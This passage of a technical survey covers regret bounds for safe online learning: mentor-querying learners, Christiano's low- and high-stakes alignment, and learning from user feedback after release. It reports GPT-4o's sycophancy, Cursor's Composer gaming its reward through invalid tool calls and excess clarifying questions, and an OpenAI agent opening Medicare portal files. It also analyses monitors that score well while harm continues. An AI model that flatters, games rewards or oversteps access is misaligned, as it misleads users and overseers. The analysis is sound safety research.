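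| New lump | Predictor proposes | Nearest stored case with that action | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.5 mm | wait | 30 mm | waits |
| 30.5 mm | operate | 42 mm | asks |
| 36 mm | wait | 30 mm | asks, and stores the answer "operate" |
| 35.5 mm | operate | 36 mm | operates |

The last decision may be a mistake, because the mentor might have waited at 35.5 mm. But the mentor operated at 36 mm, so with $L = 1$ a mistake here would add at most half a percentage point of risk. No mistake can add more than one percentage point.

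The learner also checks its predictor by asking at random, here in 10% of familiar rounds. In the 2025 version, it uses the answer only to improve the predictor and still takes its own action, though a real system could follow the answer.

To bound the total risk, suppose the mentor uses one of 16 known cut-offs. A predictor that follows the majority of the cut-offs not yet ruled out eliminates at least half of them each time an answer reveals a mistake. It therefore makes at most four mistakes if it receives every answer, and at most 40 on average if it receives an answer in only one round out of ten.

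| Rounds | Chance of a random check | Mistakes, at most | Risk added by each, at most | Total added risk, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 40 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| 100 million | 1% | 400 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1% | 4,000 | 0.000001 | 0.004 |

Over a longer horizon, the learner can make more mistakes, but it also applies a stricter test of familiarity from the start, so each mistake does much less harm. Total regret can therefore go to zero as the horizon grows, even though no round lowers it. The share of rounds in which the learner asks a question also falls, from at most about 12% over 10,000 rounds to about 1% over 100 million.

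With more features, cases are further apart and the learner has to ask questions far more often. For $n$ features and $T$ rounds, both the added risk and the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question are $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Features per case | Added risk and share of questions over a million rounds | Rounds until both reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^8$ |
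| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

The 2024 algorithm balances added risk against questions slightly differently. For one feature and a million rounds, its rates work out to a 1% added risk and questions in 10% of rounds.

### When actions have lasting effects

In the model so far, a catastrophe ends everything, but until then the learner's actions don't affect how it is judged later. The 2025 paper covers environments in which each action helps determine the next state, some states are impossible to leave, and nobody resets the learner. The aim is now a high total reward, which includes avoiding disaster.

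Measuring the harm from irreversible mistakes requires a different definition of regret. Most definitions evaluate the comparator in the states the learner reached, so they leave out lasting harm. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the learner with a mentor that starts from the same state and follows its own path. If the mentor's first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the learner's leads to 0 forever, the learner's regret over $T$ steps is $T-1$.

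The algorithm doesn't change. The proof splits regret into two parts, where $s_t$ is the learner's state and $s_t^m$ the state the mentor would have reached:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_t \bigl[r(s_t^m, \pi^m(s_t^m)) - r(s_t, \pi^m(s_t))\bigr]}_{\text{worse states}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_t \bigl[r(s_t, \pi^m(s_t)) - r(s_t, a_t)\bigr]}_{\text{worse actions}}.$$

Local generalization must now also hold for the probabilities of moving between states. If the learner's actions create a 3% total chance of ending up in different states from the mentor's, the worse states can reduce its expected reward by at most about 3% of $T$. Multiplying the subconstant bound by $T$ gives a regret bound of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, and the number of questions grows at the same rate. For one feature and a million rounds, each is about 32,000.

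A sublinear regret bound is a stronger guarantee here than before, because it limits the chance of an early mistake with lasting effects. Over a million rounds, a mistake at the start that reduces the reward by one unit in every later round loses a million units in total, so a regret of 32,000 allows at most about a 3% chance of making it. The same mistake in the last 1,000 rounds would lose at most 1,000 units, so the regret bound alone would allow it. The same algorithm also satisfies a separate bound on total added risk, which covers that case.

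Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs an exact measure of how unfamiliar a case is, but detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is a major open problem. If the learner mistakes a new kind of patient for a familiar one, it won't ask the mentor for help. The learner must also observe the full state and know the class of mentor policies, and approximating that class takes a lot of computation.

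### Bayesian learners with a mentor

Two earlier approaches start from a list of possible worlds and update the probability of each as data arrive, so they don't need a measure of distance between cases.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and an advisor, and one hypothesis must be true. The advisor never enters a trap (a state that permanently destroys value), and in every state it has at least a fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of taking the best action.

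The learner regularly samples a hypothesis according to its current probability and follows the best plan for it. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the learner's list. Otherwise it lets the advisor decide. Any action the advisor might take is safe, because the advisor avoids traps. The learner also deletes hypotheses that have become improbable, which means it asks the advisor less often but has a small chance of deleting the true hypothesis.

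This learner can become better than its advisor, unlike one that only imitates its mentor. For a horizon of a million rounds, the rates give a regret of about 32,000 and about 32 decisions handed over. The theorem uses discounted rewards, so the horizon is the number of rounds that effectively count. But the other factors are large. With ten hypotheses, five actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and recoverable mistakes that lose up to ten rounds' reward, the regret bound stays above the largest possible regret until the horizon reaches about 380 million rounds, even without its unspecified constant.

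Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow infinitely many possible worlds, provided that they can be numbered and the true one has some initial probability. Their learner takes the most probable worlds until their combined probability reaches $\beta$, then chooses the plan with the best expected reward in the worst of those worlds. It asks the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this plan, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

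The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event $E$ in a suitable class, the learner causes it for the first time with probability at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w},$$

where $w$ is the initial probability of the true world. The number $c_E$ compares this with the initial probability of a second world, which is identical until $E$ happens and pays nothing afterwards. No data can distinguish the two worlds before $E$ happens, so their relative probability never changes. If $\beta$ is high enough, the second world always remains in the set that the learner considers. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, and the learner chooses something else or asks.

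The designers don't have to describe or even foresee the catastrophe. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If $w = 0.001$ and $c_E = 0.01$, limiting the risk to 1% requires $\beta = 0.9999999$. A long initial period under the mentor's control can help by raising the probability of the true world. The result also applies to beneficial new events, so it makes the learner avoid a first cure as strongly as a first disaster.

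| | Plaut and colleagues | Kosoy | Cohen and Hutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | a class containing the mentor's policy, and a distance between cases | a finite list containing the true world and advisor | an initial probability above zero for the true world and mentor |
| Mentor or advisor | any policy in the class | avoids traps, sometimes acts optimally | any policy on the learner's list |
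| Performance in the long run | close to the mentor's | close to the best possible | at least the mentor's |
| Rates | yes | yes | none, only limits |

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the probability of asking goes to zero, but computing the learner's beliefs is infeasible except for very simple lists of worlds.

### Nobody to ask

A mentor isn't always available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing, which always has a reward of 0. The reward for acting is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The learner knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar case, and that the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from that case.

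Suppose $L = 1$ and all 1,000 cases are at distance 1,000 from the familiar one. Acting might earn 1 every time, or it might lose 999. A learner that never acts misses a total reward of 1,000 in the first situation, and a learner that tries once loses 999 in the second. No learner can guarantee sublinear regret when all cases are this unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm achieves sublinear regret when cases come independently from one fixed distribution, by acting only within a trusted region and only where the evidence doesn't already show harm.

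The method depends on inaction being safe. Inaction may be safe for a system that can leave a diagnosis to a doctor, but a surgical robot can't stop halfway through an operation without risk.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano divides AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, in two according to whether recovery from mistakes is possible. In *Low-Stakes Alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. In such a situation, the system may behave badly for a while when the inputs change, but continued training on new data corrects it before the damage becomes serious. The main remaining task is to find a good training objective.

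The formal version takes lasting effects into account. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of all that follows if the system gives output $y$ in round $t$ and behaves as intended from then on. If $y_t^*$ is the output of an aligned model, the total shortfall is

$$\sum_{t} \bigl[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\bigr].$$

Each term includes the future loss caused by that round's decision. If no decision changes $U_t$ by more than $\rho$, and retraining takes $k$ rounds to affect the system, the goal is a shortfall of order $\rho k\sqrt{T}$. With $\rho = 1$, $k = 100$ and $T$ = 1,000,000, this is 100,000 units, or 10% of the million units that the decisions could affect in total. If a single decision could destroy all million units, $\rho$ would be a million and the bound would be 100 billion units, which is meaningless when only a million can be lost.

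Christiano notes that this rate is proven only for convex losses, and neural network losses aren't convex. He gives a heuristic argument that the comparison between aligned and unaligned models may still hold, because imperfect training hurts both.

The aligned model used as the comparator can also differ from round to round. The shortfall is then a form of dynamic regret, and the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues shows that $\sqrt{T}$ regret is generally unachievable when the comparator moves. Christiano replies that one can instead compare the system with a corrected version of itself, or with the best single aligned model at the end of training. A single correction avoids the problem if it stays right throughout, but if the right correction keeps changing as the world does, the shortfall grows at a steady rate even in low-stakes retraining.

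A low-stakes setting can still be dangerous. Christiano describes a world whose safeguards allow only small changes, in which things still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that nobody understands. It can also be hard to tell in advance which decisions are high-stakes. Suppose a disaster has 100 preconditions, each harmless without the others, and each decision meets one of them. The first 99 decisions look low-stakes, and training on them gives no reason to correct them, but the last one triggers the disaster.

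Christiano's *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people won't accept it even once. During training, a judge can examine any record of observations and actions, including invented ones, and decide whether it is catastrophic. During deployment, the learner has no time to ask the judge. Plaut and colleagues' learner, by contrast, can ask only while it is acting.

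With unlimited access to the judge, developers could solve the problem by running the system in every possible environment before each real episode, adding any catastrophic record to its training data with a reward of −1, and repeating until none remains. But 100 yes-or-no observations allow about $10^{30}$ sequences, which is too many to test. A practical version replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary, a second system that learns to create situations in which the first one fails.

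Finding no failures in an adversarial search is weak evidence of safety unless the adversary is very good at finding them. If 1,000 randomly chosen test episodes contain no catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still about 0.3%. At that rate, the chance of getting through 10,000 real episodes without a catastrophe is about $10^{-13}$. The informal notes *Low vs High Stakes Alignment* discuss strengthening the adversary by letting it describe a dangerous situation without constructing it. For example, if a system would turn harmful on seeing the solution to a hard logic puzzle, the adversary can point this out without solving the puzzle.

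One reader objected that special training against catastrophes may be unnecessary, because even a modestly capable system that accepts human correction would know enough to avoid them. Wei Dai replied that producing such a system may itself require this training, since a system can behave well on average in training and still behave harmfully after release.

The same reader questioned the assumption that some policy is safe in every environment. If the judge looks only at outcomes, an environment could produce a catastrophe whatever the system does. Christiano's definition avoids this by counting a record as catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision given plausible observations. The judge must then decide which disasters were the system's fault, and a human judge may not recognise a harmful action by a system more capable than people. For such systems, Christiano proposes a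 judge that combines people with AI systems and is more competent than the system being trained.

### When yesterday's safe action becomes dangerous

Plaut and colleagues let the payoffs vary between rounds but keep the mentor's policy fixed. Together with local generalization, this limits how much the payoffs can vary. Suppose that halfway through a million rounds, a drug becomes dangerous for patients who used to tolerate it, and the mentor switches to another drug. The learner's stored cases still pair similar patients with the old drug, so it treats new patients as familiar and keeps giving them the old drug without asking the mentor.

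With one feature, the 2025 algorithm checks its predictor at random in about 3% of familiar rounds, so the first check comes, on average, after about 32 affected patients. Correcting the predictor takes more than one check. In the concrete version of the algorithm, each failed check divides a policy's weight by about 2.7. A policy that prescribes the new drug failed every relevant check during the first half million rounds, so it needs about another half million to catch up.

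If the mentor doesn't notice the change, the mentor and the learner both give the dangerous drug. Patients fare worse than if the mentor had noticed, but the learner's regret stays at zero.

A designer could add the date to the description of each case, so that old answers gradually become unfamiliar. The mentor's policy could then depend on the date and still be a fixed rule. But an extra feature raises the rates for a million rounds from 3% to 10%. The date also can't satisfy the condition that cases are spread out randomly, so the class of possible policies would need a finite Littlestone dimension. Local generalization would still fail if the drug became dangerous overnight.

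Kosoy's hypotheses also describe fixed environments and fixed advisors. Cohen and Hutter point out that in a changing environment, a mentor's past action in the same state doesn't prove that the action is still safe. They let worlds and mentors depend on the entire history, so their guarantee can cover drift, but only if the learner's list includes a world that changes as the real one does. The less probable the learner initially considers a dangerous change, the more pessimistic it has to be.

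Recent work relaxes other assumptions. Liaw and Plaut remove the mentor but keep a fixed reward function and a fixed distribution of cases. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a learner that buys experts' answers and learns to correct them. The cases and the available experts may depend on earlier events, but a single fixed matrix describes the best corrections for each expert.

A simpler precaution is to let stored answers expire, as a sliding window does. Suppose a learner with one feature and a million rounds deletes each answer after 10,000 rounds. With two actions and a distance of 0.001, it would need to ask up to about 2,000 questions in every 10,000 rounds, or 20% of all decisions, for as long as it runs. Even then, a patient who arrives just after a change could receive a treatment that the mentor approved up to 10,000 patients earlier.

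## Language models updated from user feedback after release

The learners in the previous section could ask a mentor before acting in an unfamiliar case. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can't do this in every conversation, but its developer can release a model, collect users' reactions and train the next version on them. OpenAI and the code editor company Cursor have described how they do this. Both found that a model could score well on users' reactions while behaving in ways the company didn't want.

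### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in about a year. To train an update, the company has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that in April 2025 it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

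| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| 25 April | The release is complete |
| 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a few days were enough to affect a great many conversations.

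Before release, the update had generally done well on OpenAI's stored test questions and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new model with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

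The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because it relied on much the same information. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much they used the model. If users like flattery, flattering answers raise the reward in training and also improve the test result.

OpenAI's early assessment is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. For example, suppose candid answers score 0.9 on the main signal and 0.7 on user ratings, while flattering answers score 0.7 and 0.8. Candid answers have the higher weighted average as long as ratings have less than two-thirds of the weight. They still score higher if that weight rises from 50% to 60%, but flattering answers score higher if it rises again to 70%.

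OpenAI has since promised to include sycophancy in its release tests and to block releases based on testers' impressions, even when the measurements look good. A regret bound would have added little protection. If each release counts as one round, there were about five rounds in a year. For five rounds, with the best step size and a comparator that crosses the decision set once, the gradient descent bound is 3.9, compared with a largest possible regret of 5.

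### A code-completion model that learns all day

Cursor's model Tab comes closer to the online learning protocol. It predicts a programmer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with the Tab key. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

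In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should show suggestions that have at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

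Cursor improves the model with a policy gradient, which makes actions more likely if they earned a high reward and less likely if they earned a low one. If the model takes action $a$ in state $s$ (here, the state of the code) with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the gradient of the expected reward $J$ is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s,a)\bigr].$$

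This average is correct only if the current model chose the actions. Cursor therefore releases each new version and collects fresh reactions to it before updating again. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 updates a day.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since $0.79 \times 1.28$ is about 1.01. For example, programmers who used to accept 30 suggestions and reject 70 would now accept 30 and reject 49, so the benefit is fewer interruptions. Jain gives no figures for the quality of the accepted code.

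Tab learns from bandit feedback, so if it stops making a certain kind of suggestion, it gets no feedback showing that programmers would now welcome that kind. Random variation in the model's choices helps only while the model still makes such suggestions occasionally.

This speed is unusual. For the similar feature in its Copilot assistant, GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month and tests each one offline, then with its own staff, and finally in A/B experiments.

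### How Composer avoided bad scores

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and releases the new version only if it passes a set of tests. In an A/B test, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.3% more often, users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10% faster.

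Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work. To read a file or run a command, it has to issue a tool call in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model fails 60% of the time on a type of task. An attempt with valid calls then has an expected reward of −0.2, while a discarded example contributes 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

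Another problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and the model learned to avoid a penalty for risky edits by asking the user a question instead. Clarifying questions are often useful, but the reward gave the model no incentive to stop asking them, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

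In both cases, as with the spam filter in the first section, the learner's own decision determined whether anyone scored its work. A learner that can prevent its failures from being scored can have low measured regret and still serve users poorly.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in simulation, because real users want to get things done and react when the model fails them. This is plausible for failures that users notice and dislike, such as a broken tool call. But the argument doesn't apply to sycophancy, which many users rated highly.

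### When the measured loss is not the harm

We can work out how much a wrong measure adds to regret. Let $f_t$ be the loss that the learner measures and $h_t$ the harm that matters, on the same scale. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ for any decision. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[h_t(x_t)-h_t(u_t)\bigr] \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[f_t(x_t)-f_t(u_t)\bigr] + 2\varepsilon T,$$

because replacing harm by measured loss can introduce an error of $\varepsilon$ for the learner and another for the comparator. With 10,000 rounds and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the last term is 1,000, more than twice the gradient descent bound of 458 for a path length of 10. A better algorithm can reduce only the first term, and the second grows in proportion to $T$.

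Suppose 80% of users approve of flattering answers and 70% approve of candid ones, but flattery leads to a harmful decision in 5% of conversations, compared with 1% for candour. A learner that always flatters has no regret measured by user approval. Over a million conversations, it causes 40,000 more harmful decisions than a candid model would.

Some of this harm appears only later. Someone who hears that a poor business plan is brilliant may give a thumbs-up today and lose their savings next year. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

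The model can also influence the feedback it receives, which is another case of the performative prediction described for the hospital's risk model. In Tab's gradient formula, the states come from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the model, but in practice accepted suggestions become part of the code. If Tab keeps suggesting an outdated function and programmers accept it, the function spreads through their projects, and later suggestions to use it look more natural. Regret doesn't count the benefit of a model that would have kept the function out of the code from the start.

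### Losses that are not convex

Even with the right loss, most of the earlier bounds would not apply to these models, because neural network losses aren't convex. Finding the best parameters for a non-convex loss can be computationally infeasible. Averaging decisions, which Ader relies on, can also fail. For example, if a loss is low at −1 and 1 but high at 0, averaging −1 and 1 gives 0, where the loss is high.

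In 2024, Xu and Zhang, in *Online Non-convex Learning in Dynamic Environments*, proved a dynamic regret bound that doesn't need convexity. Their algorithm restarts an older method called follow-the-perturbed-leader every $\gamma$ rounds. If the last restart was in round $s$, the learner plays an approximate solution of

$$\min_x \left[\sum_{i=s}^{t-1} f_i(x) - \langle \sigma_t, x\rangle\right],$$

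where $\sigma_t$ is a new random vector in each round. The randomness matters because an adversary who can predict the learner's decisions can choose a non-convex loss that is high exactly there.

As with Rexp3, the expected regret is of order $T/\sqrt{\gamma} + \gamma V_T$, and the best restart interval gives a rate of $T^{2/3}V_T^{1/3}$. For 10,000 rounds and a variation budget of 10, that interval is 100 rounds and the rate is 1,000. A second version doesn't take $V_T$ as an input. It runs copies that restart every 2, 4, 8 and more rounds, and chooses one of them at random in each round instead of averaging their decisions.

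The rate matches the one for convex losses, but the assumptions are demanding. The learner must see the whole loss function after every round, whereas Cursor sees only how users react to what its model did. The learner also needs a solver that gets close to the best parameters overall, which Xu and Zhang consider reasonable because simple methods often find good solutions in practice.

If those assumptions hold exactly, however, a simpler learner that plays the best decision of the previous round has a better bound. Its worst-case dynamic regret after the first round is at most $2V_T$, which is 20 here, and the proof in the first section does not require convexity. Ordinary noise makes both bounds much weaker. If chance differences between users change the measured loss by 0.1 from each round to the next, $V_T$ is about 1,000 even when nothing has really changed, and the rate for the restarted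 algorithm is about 4,600.

The bound also becomes less useful as the number of parameters $d$ grows. Suppose each parameter has a range of 1 and changing it by one unit changes the loss by at most 1. The first term of Xu and Zhang's bound then includes a factor of at least $250\,d^{3/2}$, while the largest possible regret is $dT$. The bound can fall below that maximum only if the algorithm runs for more than $62{,}500\,d$ rounds between restarts. For a model with a billion parameters, that many rounds would take about 430 years at Tab's 400 million requests a day.

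Many researchers therefore use a weaker target called local regret, which measures how far the learner is from a point where no small change would reduce the loss. A popular version uses the average of the last $w$ losses. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (Hallak, 2026) shows that this version can be very misleading. In the paper's example, $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and the loss alternates between $x$ and $-x$. If $w$ is even, the average over a full window is zero everywhere, so a learner that always plays 0 looks perfect. Its loss is 0 in every round, but the best decision has a loss of −1, so its dynamic regret over 10,000 rounds is 10,000.

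The losses in this example are linear, so the problem arises even with convex losses. The example shows that a low windowed score doesn't indicate whether the learner follows the changes. It doesn't show that a better general-purpose algorithm exists, because the best decision jumps from one end to the other every round and no useful bound holds when it moves that much.

Hallak instead measures the slope of each round's own loss. For convex losses, a low total on this measure guarantees low dynamic regret, but he proves that no algorithm can keep the total sublinear unless something limits how much the losses change. A neural network can score perfectly and still be sycophantic if no small adjustment would improve it, even when a very different model would be much better.

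### Feedback that arrives late

Tab gets its reactions within moments and Composer usually within an hour, but some harm takes much longer to discover. Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays*, work out what waiting does to dynamic regret when the losses are convex. Their basic algorithm takes one gradient step for each piece of feedback, in order of arrival. If the average delay is $\bar d$ rounds, where a delay of 1 means that feedback arrives at the end of the same round, its dynamic regret is at most

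$$(2D + P_T)\,G\sqrt{\bar d\, T} + C.$$

The first term grows with the delay because the learner has to take smaller steps. Suppose 25 gradients are outstanding, all measured at nearly the same old decision. If the learner took a full step for each, it would move 25 times in the same direction before getting feedback on the first step. With $D = G = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, the step size therefore falls from 0.01 to 0.002.

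The term $C$ is zero if feedback arrives in the same order as the decisions. Otherwise, an old gradient may move the learner towards a point that the comparator has already left. If $d$ is the longest delay, $C$ is at most $2dGP_T$. For example, if the path length is 10 and the longest delay is 100 rounds, $C$ can add up to $2{,}000G$ to the bound.

An improved algorithm runs several copies with different step sizes, much as Ader does, and weights them by their delayed losses. The table is for feedback that arrives in order and a path length of 10. The last column omits constants.

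| Average delay in rounds | Bound for one step size | Rate with several step sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 332 |
| 25 | 6,000 | 1,658 |
| 100 | 12,000 | 3,317 |

The largest possible regret is 10,000, so the basic bound is already useless at a delay of 100. If feedback arrives out of order, the improved algorithm's rate depends on the longest delay rather than the average delay, and Wan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

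Adding users doesn't solve this problem, because the regret per round depends on the delay as a share of the whole deployment. Doubling the traffic doubles both the number of rounds in the deployment and the number that pass before feedback arrives. Even for a comparator that never moves, the basic bound reaches the largest possible regret when the average delay is a quarter of the deployment's length, so it guarantees nothing for a model that stays in use for a year if harm takes three months to come to light.

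Harm can take that long to discover. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI learned of it only in August. The agent was not formally an online learner and no regret bound applied to it, so the case shows only how late a developer can find out about harm. The gap was at least six weeks, in which a model updated every five hours would go through more than 200 versions. If such a model caused the harm, its developer would have to work out which version was responsible and whether later versions could still cause it.

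### Regulating risk with a regret bound

Another proposal uses a separate learner to regulate the AI system without changing the system itself. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) describes a monitor that has access only to a deployed system's inputs and outputs. From these it estimates separate risk ratings between 0 and 1 for the system's data, hardware and model. It can then intervene, for instance by restricting access to a dataset, limiting computing power or requiring human approval for risky actions.

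The learner is the policy that chooses these interventions, with parameters $\psi$. Its loss in round $t$ is

$$J_t(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_S \hat S_{t+1} + \sum_j \lambda_j\,(\rho^{(j)}_{t+1} - \bar B^{(j)})_+ + \lambda_C\, C(c_t)\right].$$

Here $\hat S$ is surprise, which is high when the monitor assigned a low probability to the system's behaviour. The next term measures how far each risk rating $\rho^{(j)}$ exceeds its threshold $\bar B^{(j)}$, and the last is the penalty for the intervention $c_t$. The weights $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms.

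The monitor uses its own model to predict the surprise and the risk ratings before the next interaction, so none of these terms measures observed harm. Banerjee and Raju say explicitly that surprise isn't a measure of risk, since an unexpected interaction may be harmless and a harmful one may be unsurprising. For example, a chatbot that flatters everyone can do harm while behaving predictably. If its risk rating is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.3, the excess is zero, and any intervention would only worsen the monitor's score. Doing nothing can then be the best policy by this measure, in which case a monitor that does nothing has zero regret even though the harm continues.

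Banerjee and Raju's dynamic regret theorem applies the gradient descent bound for the common step size to this loss, with the best policy for each round as the comparator. They acknowledge that the bound weakens when conditions change abruptly, which is when a regulator may be needed most.

The theorem also assumes a known horizon, bounded gradients and a loss that is convex in the policy's parameters. Banerjee and Raju say that policies based on deep neural networks need not meet these conditions. Simple rules can violate them too. If a policy requires human approval whenever the risk rating passes some cut-off, a tiny change in the cut-off can switch the intervention on or off and make the loss jump. The monitor's own learning can also increase the path length. Each time the monitor updates its model of the system, $J_t$ can change, so the best policy can move even when the deployed system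 behaves exactly as before.

Banerjee and Raju warn that regret results of this kind don't guarantee safety at each step. For that they give a separate theorem, under which all the true risks stay within their budgets over a finite horizon with probability at least $1-\delta$. The theorem requires the monitor to estimate the chance of exceeding a budget to within a known margin, and interventions to keep those chances low enough.

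This condition is much harder to meet than it may sound. If the allowed failure probability is 5% over 10,000 steps, and the designer splits it equally across the three components and all the steps, each component may exceed its budget at a given step with a probability of at most one in 600,000. Confirming a rate that low from experience, at 95% confidence, would take about 1.8 million independent steps without a breach. Someone would also have to recognise any breach, but the components' true risks are generally not observable, which is why the monitor has to estimate them.
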